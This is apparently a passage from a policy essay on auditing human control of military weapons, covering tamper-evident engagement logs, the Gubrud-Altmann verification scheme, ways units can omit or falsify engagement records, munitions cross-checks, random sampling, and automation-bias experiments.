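Suppose the inspector holds only the root and asks for entry 3. The army supplies the entry along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The inspector hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂. If the result equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when the army sealed it. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other three entries.

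The proof needed two hashes for four entries, and it needs only one more each time the log doubles. Bayer and colleagues calculated that a log of *N* entries needs log₂ *N* hashes, rounded up, so a million entries need 20. At 32 bytes each, these take up 640 bytes. A proof from a hash chain would need half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2009 paper by Crosby and Wallach of Rice University, describes a log of 80 million events built on this principle. A proof that a random event was in the log took 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a 2007 desktop computer, so calculating the hashes would not burden an army.

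Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. A log-keeper who knows that nobody will check a particular code can change the entries it covers without being caught. The keeper can also maintain two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor. To catch this, auditors have to compare the codes they have received and demand proof that each later version contains everything in the earlier one. Their design works even if the keeper is entirely dishonest, but it requires at least one incorruptible auditor.

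Merkle trees already support public logs of the certificates that authenticate websites. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) describes how anyone who has seen a signed timestamp from such a log can later demand proof that the certificate is in it. If the log's operator cannot provide the proof, that is evidence that something is wrong. Anyone can inspect these logs, whereas an engagement log would be secret, and perhaps only one organisation would be entitled to check it.

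### The Gubrud and Altmann scheme

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) is the most developed proposal for applying these methods to weapons, and one of the earliest. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts who want limits on military robots. They imagined a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and permits remotely operated ones. The same drone could be either, depending on its software. Armies would consider inspecting that software too intrusive, and *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that a state could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. The scheme therefore checks after an attack whether a person controlled it.

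The scheme separates the full record from its seal. The state keeps the full record in what Altmann calls "black boxes" in a later version of the scheme. The seals go into "glass boxes", whose hardware and software are open for inspection.

| Where | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Console, black box | The video and data shown to the operator, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the responsible operator and commander |
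| Console, glass box | A hash of that record and the time of the command to engage |
| Weapon, black box | Launches, shots and other engagement actions, with their times |
| Weapon, glass box | A hash of the weapon's record, the time of firing, and a copy of the console's hash and time |
| Inspecting body | The hashes and times from both glass boxes |

In the invented log entry from earlier, the operator pressed "approve" at 14:02:51 and the weapon fired at 14:03:05. The console's glass box hashes the record of the moments up to and including the command and stores the hash with the time, 14:02:51. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a use-of-force identifier. The glass box on the weapon detects the shot, independently or from a signal the weapon provides, and stores the time, 14:03:05, with a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the engagement, the console's box sends its identifier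 over the weapon's communications link, and the weapon's box stores a copy.

The console's time must be earlier than the weapon's because a command cannot cause a shot that has already happened. If the console's box showed 14:03:20, the attack would have been approved 15 seconds after the weapon fired. The copy of the identifier in the weapon's box shows that this weapon was in contact with this console at the time.

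A command logged before the shot doesn't prove that the command caused it, since the software might already have chosen the target and been about to fire regardless. The comparison also works only if the clocks agree. A 14-second margin leaves room for error, but if the operator approved one second before the shot, a clock that was two seconds off could reverse the order.

Inspectors would visit periodically to confirm that the boxes worked and that the state had installed them properly, and to download the identifiers. Altmann's 2024 version also allows the inspecting body to download them remotely from a national server. At this stage, the inspecting body would have no video or names. It would request the full record of a particular engagement months later, though probably not much more than a year, when the information no longer affected the fighting. The inspectors would hash the record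 they received and compare the result with the stored hash. If the two differed, or if the state couldn't produce the record, the state would have failed to show that a person was in control.

Altmann would have the inspectors choose engagements at random or because something looked suspicious. For example, a weapon might have reacted too quickly for a human to have made the decision, or a swarm might have split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled.

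Random checks would be effective against the commander who added 35 approvals at the end of the month, because each altered record would fail to match its hash. Inspectors who requested five of the 100 records would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 35, and with ten records the chance would be 99%. They could expose the fraud by reading only 10% of the log, which no headquarters could do with a body count.

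The identifiers in the inspectors' database contain times as well as hashes. Gubrud and Altmann argued that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish" there, which is true of the hashes. But an enemy could use the times to learn how many engagements a state had fought and when, unless the boxes concealed the times too.

Weapons that explode on their target are a harder case, because the explosion also destroys the glass box. For these, Altmann suggests that the weapon immediately send its pre-attack data to the control station, which would calculate and store both hashes. This loses much of the benefit of having two boxes, because a crew that wanted to deceive the inspectors could invent the weapon's data and seal it together with the station's own. The record would also end with the weapon's last transmission.

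Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need to be devised, and that cheating and possible countermeasures "need to be studied systematically". The 2013 paper likewise called the scheme a conceptual sketch. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. He sees political will as the main obstacle. States could also try the scheme before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

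### What a valid seal leaves open

A matching hash is very strong evidence that a record has not changed since the army sealed it, but not that the record was true when it was sealed. Crosby and Wallach state that their log cannot keep out "junk". In their design, the people who create the entries may be independent of the people who keep the log, but with a weapon both usually work for the same state.

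A matching hash does not show that the log is complete. If an army deletes an entry after sealing it, inspectors can detect the deletion because they will have a hash that matches no entry. But the hashes won't reveal an engagement that never reached a glass box, because no hash was made for it.

A recorder can accurately store false input. If an enemy transmits a false navigation signal, the log will contain the position the drone calculated rather than its actual position. A dishonest crew could run a simulated engagement through the console while the weapon attacked something else, and the glass box would seal the simulation. The hash would match when inspectors checked it, though they might notice that the shadows in the video were wrong for the time of day.

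A command can also be recorded under the wrong person's name. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular individual. They suggest filming the operator's hands and making the weapon work only with physical keys for which the operator and commander are personally accountable. Video makes it harder for one soldier to stand in for another, as the smartest man in the squad did in the Army's online courses. But video of the hands doesn't show the operator's face, and if someone lends out a key, its use is still recorded under the owner's name.

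A thief who copies a signing key can produce new entries that look genuine until somebody discovers the theft. Bayer and colleagues showed that an older entry remains trustworthy if a time-stamping service stamped both the entry and its signature before the theft, because only the rightful owner could have signed at that time. An archive can use the same method to renew its timestamps before an ageing hash function becomes unsafe. The new stamp must cover the document as well as the old certificate, although Haber and Stornetta had originally thought the certificate alone was enough. These protections matter because a court might need records of war decades later.

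Falsification is hardest to prevent when a state controls both boxes between inspections. If its engineers can extract the keys or feed the boxes invented data, they can pair a real shot at 14:03:05 with a made-up operator approval at 14:02:51. The times will be in the right order and every hash will match. Tamper-resistant hardware makes this harder, but the whole scheme then depends on the boxes withstanding technicians who can work on them for months.

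Even so, a forger has to act before the seal goes out, when he may not yet know which engagements will matter. He has to fake convincing video as well as a number, and he needs engineers who will keep quiet. A state might manage that for a few important attacks. An ordinary unit commander who wants to report 95% instead of 60% probably could not, as long as someone outside his unit controlled the keys and collected the hashes. An engagement log is therefore much better protection against a unit deceiving its own headquarters than against a government deceiving other governments.

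### Machine records against human reports

Cryptography can protect a machine's record, but that is worth doing only if the record is more accurate than what people would have reported. A military disaster and a large study of air pollution suggest that machine records can be more accurate.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 and concluded that it was flying at fighter speed and descending to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the plane was in fact flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

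The investigators knew this from magnetic tapes recorded aboard the ship. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says the Aegis combat system's radar, command and weapons-control computers stored the signals they processed on these tapes. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily, and data and testimony from a second American ship, USS Sides, supported that flight path.

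The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how quickly the human account departed from the data. The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor responsible for passing on tactical information began to report that it was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, the captain decided to fire, when the aircraft was above 13,000 feet. Three other members of the watch supported the sailor's belief, though it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for why the reports contradicted the data.

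Without the tapes, an inquiry would have heard four crew members agree on a descent that did not happen. The Aegis data showed that they were wrong, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted the data as accurate even though they embarrassed his own service. But the case concerns error under extreme stress rather than falsification, since nothing in Crowe's account suggests that the sailor was lying.

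The tapes also did not settle who was to blame. Crowe thought the altitude reports alone were unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. He found no culpable conduct on board and assigned principal responsibility to Iran. An audit of the displayed information might have scored the ship well, because the correct altitude was available and the crew misread it.

Like the sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the ship's identification equipment may have registered a real signal from the wrong source. It picked up a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not transmitting that code. An operator had set the equipment to listen at the range of Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airfield from which the airliner took off. To follow an aircraft, the operator had to move the setting by hand. Crowe thought the equipment might have detected a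 different aircraft.

The evidence from China concerns deliberate misreporting more directly. The central government had to rely on local officials for air-pollution figures and suspected some officials of tampering with them. It introduced automatic monitoring in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), and cities switched over on different days.

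In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used those dates to measure how much the figures changed. They estimated 654 regression discontinuity designs, which compare readings just before and just after a switch. Changing the monitoring system does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump points to a change in the reporting. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles no more than 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic figures were right, the earlier ones had shown only about 74% of the true pollution (100 ÷ 135).

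In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities with higher actual pollution. Residents seem to have taken the new figures seriously, since online searches rose by 200% for face masks and 28% for air filters.

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, independently reproduced the results and found that they held up with different weather data and more flexible statistical models. They also checked aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much light airborne particles block, which did not depend on the local reports. It showed no jump in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it, so it is unlikely that the air happened to get worse when the monitors arrived.

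Some of the 35% may still have an innocent explanation, such as new instruments that read higher than the old ones, but the figure is strong evidence that results can change a great deal when the people they might embarrass no longer do the measuring. A defence ministry could run a similar test when it introduced engagement logs. If a unit's review rate dropped from 95% to 60% in the week that automated logging replaced self-reporting, the ministry would have good reason to doubt the earlier figures.

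The comparison with weapons is imperfect, partly because instruments can't measure scrutiny the way they measure dust. The motives for monitoring may also differ. China's central government introduced the monitors because it wanted to know what local officials were hiding. A defence ministry that wants to find careless units has a similar motive, but one that mainly wants to reassure other countries may prefer the higher figure.

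Machine records can also do great harm when people trust them too much. From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

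In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

Hash chains and signatures might have exposed the remote changes, but they would not have corrected the errors the bugs caused. Sealing a wrong balance could even have made it look more reliable to a jury. Similarly, an engagement log with a faulty clock might show that the weapon fired before the approval, and the operator would have only their memory with which to dispute an apparently perfect record.

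Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed the computer had worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, which a sub-postmaster without access to Horizon's internal records could rarely do. The older rule would be safer for engagement logs. It would require a ministry that claimed a 95% review rate, or a prosecutor who accused an operator of firing without approval, to show first that the sensors, clocks and recorders had worked on the day.

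## What can be kept out of the log

A defence ministry could show that its sensors, clocks and recorders worked perfectly all day and still have no record of a particular engagement, because nothing triggered the recorder. A unit can raise its review rate from 60% to 95% by leaving unreviewed engagements out of the log, without falsifying an entry or breaking a tamper seal.

An engagement can go missing from the log at any point between the software first suggesting a target and someone deleting the video. Some gaps are accidental, caused by a badly written rule or a broken camera, but an auditor who has only the log usually can't tell them from deliberate ones.

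### What starts the recorder

A recorder can run whenever the control station has power, start when the software displays a target, or start only when the operator presses a button. Continuous recording gives the crew the least control over what is logged, but it uses a lot of storage. A button lets the crew choose which engagements are logged and therefore which ones an auditor will hear about.

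Police forces face a similar choice with body cameras. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten experiments that randomly assigned patrol shifts to have cameras or not. On average, the cameras made no difference to how often officers used force, but force fell at some sites and rose at others. The researchers had planned in advance to compare sites by how far officers followed the recording rule, which gave officers no discretion about when to film.

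Knowt's *Increases in Police Use of Force and Body-Worn Cameras*, a set of study notes on the paper, compares shifts with and without cameras. With cameras, force fell by 37% where officers followed the rule and rose by 71% where they chose when to switch the camera on and off. Where officers disregarded the protocol on both kinds of shift, the difference was not significant.

Cameras were assigned to shifts at random, but compliance with the rule was not random, so the police forces that broke it may have had other problems. A systematic review, *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, found a similar pattern across more studies, with larger falls in the use of force where policies allowed less discretion. According to the review, this did not show that strict policies significantly reduce the use of force. These figures do not measure how many incidents went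 unrecorded, but they suggest that officers may behave differently when they control the camera.

Engineers can enforce a recording rule more strictly than a police chief can, by wiring the recorder to the weapon's arming switch so that the weapon won't fire unless the recorder is running. Soldiers would reasonably object that a broken disk could then get them killed, and an army would probably insist on an override. The log would have to include every use of the override, because otherwise a unit could hide engagements by falsely reporting broken disks.

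### Where the camera points

A recorder stores only what the camera is pointed at. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) examines 1,311 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which The New York Times obtained through information requests and lawsuits. An analyst who captured images of strikes told the newspaper that superior officers would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target.

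That is one anonymous account, and it does not show how often this happened or which units did it. But the newspaper often found omissions, redactions and missing documents in cases involving Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed much of the air war in Syria. Captain Bill Urban, spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), said in response to the wider findings that the military did its best to understand the harm its operations caused, and that reaching different conclusions from outside groups did not make the effort less sincere.

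A recording can miss civilian deaths if it ends too soon, even when nobody turns the camera away. In January 2017 an air strike hit houses in the Zerai district of Mosul. The military rejected a report of civilian deaths after finding none in the video of the aftermath, which lasted 1 minute and 22 seconds. Rescuers often wait before approaching a bombed building because they fear a second strike, so a video that short may end before they carry anyone out. Khan found that 16 civilians had died, and the Pentagon acknowledged the casualties in September 2020.

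Even an honest crew has to choose between a close view and a wide one. During a strike on a funeral in Mosul in February 2017, two aircraft zoomed in on an important target, and the strike injured two civilians. The military's review suggested that another aircraft could have provided a wider view. Auditors who checked the displayed information might confirm that the operator had an excellent view of the target without learning what lay outside the frame.

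If the log also stored each camera's direction and zoom, an auditor could at least see when someone had turned the camera away and how much ground it covered. Requiring a minimum recording time after impact would prevent some of the short clips.

### What came before the approval

A log that begins with the operator's approval doesn't show how the target reached the operator's screen. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States began strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said that month that machine-learning software had helped identify the targets. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding objects in images and other sensor data. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq.

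Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, quotes a CENTCOM spokesperson on whether AI had caused the error. The spokesperson first said that after an internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

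That answer concerned matching one strike to a list, so it does not prove that nobody kept the software's suggestions. A classified system may hold them. But the answer makes the denial hard to rely on, because investigators may have found no indication only because they never looked. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and reported that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets.

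The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Maven, has since created a standard disclosure for intelligence products generated with AI. If a control station copied that disclosure into the engagement log, along with the software version and the time of the AI's suggestion, an auditor could look up the answer CENTCOM said it could not give.

Where the log starts also changes the rejection rate. Suppose software proposes 200 targets, an analyst discards 90 of them, and the operator refuses 10 of the remaining 110. The rejection rate is 9% if the log starts at the operator's console and 50% if it starts with the software's proposals. Both figures are accurate, and an army could publish whichever suited it.

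### Fields that people fill in

An engagement log will probably need some typed fields, because no sensor can register a person's reasons. In the American strike chats, crews typed how many men, women and children they could see. Before a strike on a car in Mosul in February 2017, nobody typed anything about the people standing on the pavement, although the video showed them. The strike killed seven civilians, according to Khan. She also found that officials had mostly left blank or redacted the fields for causes and lessons on the military's assessment forms.

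Automatic recording may make written reports more complete, because people who know that a recording exists have less to gain by leaving something out. Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Technology*, found in an experiment that police body cameras reduced the rate of incomplete written reports by 5.9%, while notifications of domestic violence rose by 69%.

The most serious allegation about a typed log concerns an American air strike near Baghuz, Syria, on 18 March 2019. The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reports that an F-15E dropped three bombs on a crowd of women and children after a special operations unit, Task Force 9, called in the strike. CENTCOM said 80 people died, of whom 16 were fighters, four were civilians and 60 could not be clearly identified as either.

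The strike log recorded the attack as self-defence, which allowed the unit to skip much of the usual vetting. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the operations centre in Qatar, reported concerns that the unit was adding details to the log to justify that classification. He later told the Senate Armed Services Committee by email that a unit had intentionally made false log entries, according to an excerpt of the Times article in RallyPoint's *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians*.

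Some evidence was also missing, which is a separate problem from falsification, such as inventing a justification. Gene Tate, who worked on the case for the Pentagon's inspector general, obtained video from several drones but could not locate the footage from the task force's own drone. He also received two versions of the unit's casualty report. One included an opinion by a task force lawyer and an operations officer that the strike might have violated the law of armed conflict, but the copy from CENTCOM did not.

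U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) summarises the Army's later, very different conclusion. General Michael Garrett's team examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. Garrett found that the officer who authorised the strikes had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area, had relied on partly inaccurate data through no fault of his own, and had violated neither the rules of engagement nor the law of war. Officials had submitted reports late, but Garrett found no evidence that they meant to conceal anything. He agreed with an earlier finding that a 2019 complaint to the inspector general was unsubstantiated.

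The published summary does not mention the strike log, so outsiders can't see how Garrett dealt with the disputed entries. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2022) asked the Pentagon to publish the full review. Common Dreams (2022) quotes someone involved in the case, who objected that the casualties had gone unreported rather than reported late.

An engagement log could not have established whether the strike was self-defence, since that is a judgement. But if the station had sealed each entry promptly, the log would have shown when someone wrote the justification, and an auditor could have compared the first account with the final one.

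### What counts as one engagement

Whoever defines an engagement also decides how many approvals a unit needs. On 13 January 2017 American forces bombed a building in Mosul that they believed held four fighters. The building only partly collapsed, and video showed eight unarmed people moving in the rubble before a second strike brought the building down. Military reviewers assessed that some of the eight were children. The strike team had reported no civilians, and the reviewers said the drone's angle had obscured the view. The military concluded that eight civilians had died.

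The second of two such strikes needs its own review if the unit logs it as a separate engagement, but the unit can instead log both strikes as one. A single approval then covers both, and nothing in the log shows that the second strike should have been reviewed.

A unit can also move engagements into a category that the metric ignores. The New York Times reported that by late 2018, Task Force 9 claimed self-defence for about 80% of the air strikes it called in. An army might reasonably exempt self-defence from a review requirement, because soldiers under fire have little time for a long review. But the unit in the running example could then label 37 of its unreviewed engagements as self-defence and report that it reviewed 60 out of 63, with all 100 still in the log.

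Sometimes an event goes uncounted because nobody finishes the paperwork. Garrett found that officials had never taken the administrative steps to close the Baghuz case, and closing it would have put it in reports to Congress.

A log can also omit a strike because the strike falls outside its scope. The British government gave Airwars a log of all Royal Air Force strikes that killed militants. The log listed none in Syria on 26 March 2018, although the defence secretary had told parliament that a strike there that day hit three fighters and a civilian. Airwars questioned whether the strike had been part of the coalition mission. If it was not, the log might have been accurate for the missions it covered, but its readers could not tell which missions those were.

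Gaps in a log do more harm when officials treat it as complete. Khan found that when the American military classed a claim as "noncredible", more than half the time it was because it could find no matching strike or found too many possible matches. The logs it searched were often incomplete or inaccurate, and the coalition often knew this. Officials could therefore treat a missing entry as evidence that no strike had taken place.

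### How long the files last

Even a complete record is useless to an auditor if someone deletes it before the audit. Khan found that some units had not preserved footage as the rules required, or could not or would not find it. Korsak ordered the units involved at Baghuz to keep nine pieces of evidence, including video, but such an order works only if someone notices the problem early.

Many problems come to light long after the event. The defence secretary ordered Garrett's review 32 months after the Baghuz strike, and the Pentagon took about 44 months to acknowledge the deaths in Zerai. A system that automatically erased video after a year would have destroyed the evidence in both cases without anyone deciding to hide it.

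The army would have to keep the full record, not just its hash, for as long as inspectors might ask for it, because nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash. It would also have to stop the automatic deletion of any record that became the subject of a complaint.

### Drones that fly without a link

Some weapons leave no console record of an attack because nobody is connected to them when they strike. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and software on board can then choose a target and carry out the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When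 Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, he also said that the drones had no communications link at the time. Manufacturers have an interest in making their products sound capable, so his account needs independent confirmation.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The wreckage contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself.

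When jamming leaves a drone without pilot input, there is usually no way to verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. The explosion will usually destroy the recorder, and a drone without a link can't send its data home first. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify it at all, which is slightly too strong, since someone might recover a drone with its memory intact. The two-box scheme relies on a last transmission from weapons that destroy themselves, so it would receive nothing from a drone without a link.

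The launch record would survive. It could show who released the drone, in which area, for how long and against what category of target, so an auditor could judge whether those limits were sensible. The auditor should not let the unit exclude these flights for lack of data, because the unit's approval rate could then rise whenever its drones lost contact. Each of these flights should count as an unapproved engagement unless the record shows that a person chose the particular target before the link failed.

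### Records that the unit does not keep

To find omissions, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log. Munitions are a good place to start because the people who issue and load them usually don't approve targets. An armourer knows how many bombs went onto an aircraft, and the ground crew can count how many came back.

Comparing the total munitions used with the number of logged engagements reveals only large omissions. The New York Times reported that nearly 1,000 strikes in Syria and Iraq in 2019 used 4,729 bombs and missiles, or about 4.7 per strike. If a unit used 473 munitions in 100 engagements but logged only 63 of the engagements, its apparent average would rise from 4.7 to 7.5 munitions per engagement, which should prompt questions. If it left out only two engagements, the average would rise to 4.8, a change too small for anyone to notice.

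An auditor can do better by matching individual munitions to log entries. Each entry would list serial numbers, and the unit would have to explain any bomb that had left the store but neither returned nor appeared in an entry. A dishonest unit could still assign the bomb to a logged strike nearby, so the auditor should also check the entry against the aircraft's record of when and where it released the bomb.

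Cheap drones are harder to account for because armies expect to lose so many. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million (Kallenborn 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*). If a unit draws 1,000 drones from storage and logs 600 attacks, jamming and crashes may explain the other 400, but some of those may have hit something in attacks the unit left out of the log.

Separate records of the same attack provide another check. The unit that requests a strike, the crew that carries it out and the centre that coordinates the aircraft can each keep their own. The Baghuz strike came to light partly because of such separate records. Staff in Qatar were watching video from a high-definition drone that, according to CENTCOM, the task force did not know was overhead. The New York Times reported that the video showed two or three armed men who did not appear to be fighting. Analysts watching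 it had noted in their chat log that women and children were present.

Having several groups of witnesses doesn't guarantee a complete record. In Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, the Times reporter Dave Philipps described a Talon Anvil strike on a building in the Syrian village of Karama in March 2017. Members of the wider team, which included drone crews and analysts in the United States, saw the video, counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured, and reported them. When the newspaper later gave CENTCOM the date, place and team, it denied that the strike had happened. The munitions records should have shown that a 500-pound bomb was missing, but only someone who compared them with the strike log would have noticed.

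### What a recovered drone can show

If the attacking state won't produce a log, investigators may be able to examine the weapon. Kallenborn argues that monitoring production works for nuclear weapons because enrichment plants are hard to hide, whereas autonomy lies mainly in software. He would concentrate on how armies use their weapons. A downed drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video, and its components can help show whether a person could have controlled it.

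It is strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously if it has no means of receiving remote input, and strong evidence that it did not if it has no chip designed for AI. Finding an AI chip is little evidence either way, because the drone may have used it only to steer towards a target that a person had chosen.

In the Zaporizhzhia case, the missing antenna is therefore better evidence than the Nvidia chip. But a pilot can steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, without radio, so investigators would have to rule out a cable before concluding that nobody was in control.

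Kallenborn also suggests watching drones in flight for signs like those Altmann proposed, such as reactions too fast for a human. A large number of drones is weaker evidence of autonomy unless they adapt together to events, since they can all follow preprogrammed routes.

Military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators often lack the kind of reference software they have for commercial models. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics* adds that home-built and heavily modified drones pose their own problems, and that analysts need to study the remote controller and any mobile device as well as the aircraft. The crew usually still has the controller and mobile device after an attack.

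The drones that investigators recover are also an unrepresentative sample. Many of them crashed, failed to explode or were shot down. The enemy often collects them, and it has reasons to allege a violation.

### Choosing what to check

Auditors can't investigate every engagement in a long war, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share *p* of engagements is defective and an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one defect is

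1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an army carried out 10,000 engagements and 200 of them, or 2%, had no approval. If an auditor checks 50 engagements at random, the chance that all of them were approved is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the auditor has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that wasn't. With 150 checks, that chance rises to about 95%. Finding none in 150 checks is therefore good evidence that fewer than 2% of the engagements lacked approval.

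Auditing a sample of engagements can reveal omissions only if the auditor draws the sample from a list that is independent of the log. If a unit carries out 10,000 engagements and leaves the 200 unapproved ones out of the log, an auditor could read all 9,800 entries without finding a problem. A list of munitions that left the store would include those used in the missing engagements, and the auditor would count any engagement traced from that list but absent from the log as a defect.

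The munitions records do not have to be complete. If they missed 50 of the 200 hidden engagements, 150 checks would still find at least one of the others about 90% of the time. Gaps that the munitions records share with the log matter more. If a secrecy rule kept all special operations strikes out of both, sampling would not find them.

Reports from people on the ground can fill some of those gaps because they don't depend on military records. Khan found that about 37% of the civilian-casualty allegations the American military accepted came from earlier investigations on the ground by journalists or non-governmental organisations. But such reports mostly concern strikes that harmed civilians, in places an investigator could reach. An unreviewed attack that happened to hit the right target would probably never appear in them.

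Sampling is more likely to reveal a common shortcut than a single disaster. In a year with 1,000 strikes, a random sample of 150 has a 15% chance of including any particular strike. The Baghuz strike became public because people who had seen the video or worked on the case kept complaining, so auditors also need the authority to investigate a strike when someone reports it.

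## When the log is accurate but the review was not real

The unit in the running example can still report 95% even when auditors have traced every munition to a log entry and every hash matches. An operator only has to click "approve" on 35 engagements without examining them. To catch this, auditors need evidence of how the operator decided, which no part of a weapon records directly.

### Why a decision has no answer key

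Two operators might each look at the same image for 40 seconds and approve the same attack. Their log entries would be identical even if one compared the building with last week's image and checked the courtyard for children while the other thought about going home.

The outcome of an attack is also a poor guide to whether the operator really reviewed it. A careful operator can approve a strike on the wrong house because the intelligence was false. And if the software is right nine times out of ten, an operator who approves everything it proposes without checking will also be right nine times out of ten.

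An examiner avoids this problem by setting questions with known answers. Researchers who study automated advice do the same, so they can measure how often people accept wrong advice.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead an operator to approve a target the software wrongly proposed (an error of commission) or to overlook a school the software did not mark (an error of omission). In the second case, the log would show an ordinary approval. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that deserves trust.

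Few experiments have used military participants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under, had some university education and had done the same task in 2022.

Each participant decided ten times whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and the researchers hid part of the picture. After most answers, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing and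 training.

The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, but the cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, yet members of the public still followed wrong advice in 9% of trials.

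Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice identifications right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets had also volunteered for a little course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a tired officer would act at a real console.

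The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-placed trust, and testing does usually make a system more reliable. But in the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. A commander might similarly make operators less watchful just by telling them that the software had passed its tests.

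Training could have mixed effects. The 2022 data came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that experiment to study the effect of knowing about AI. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on AI could make some of them trust it too much.

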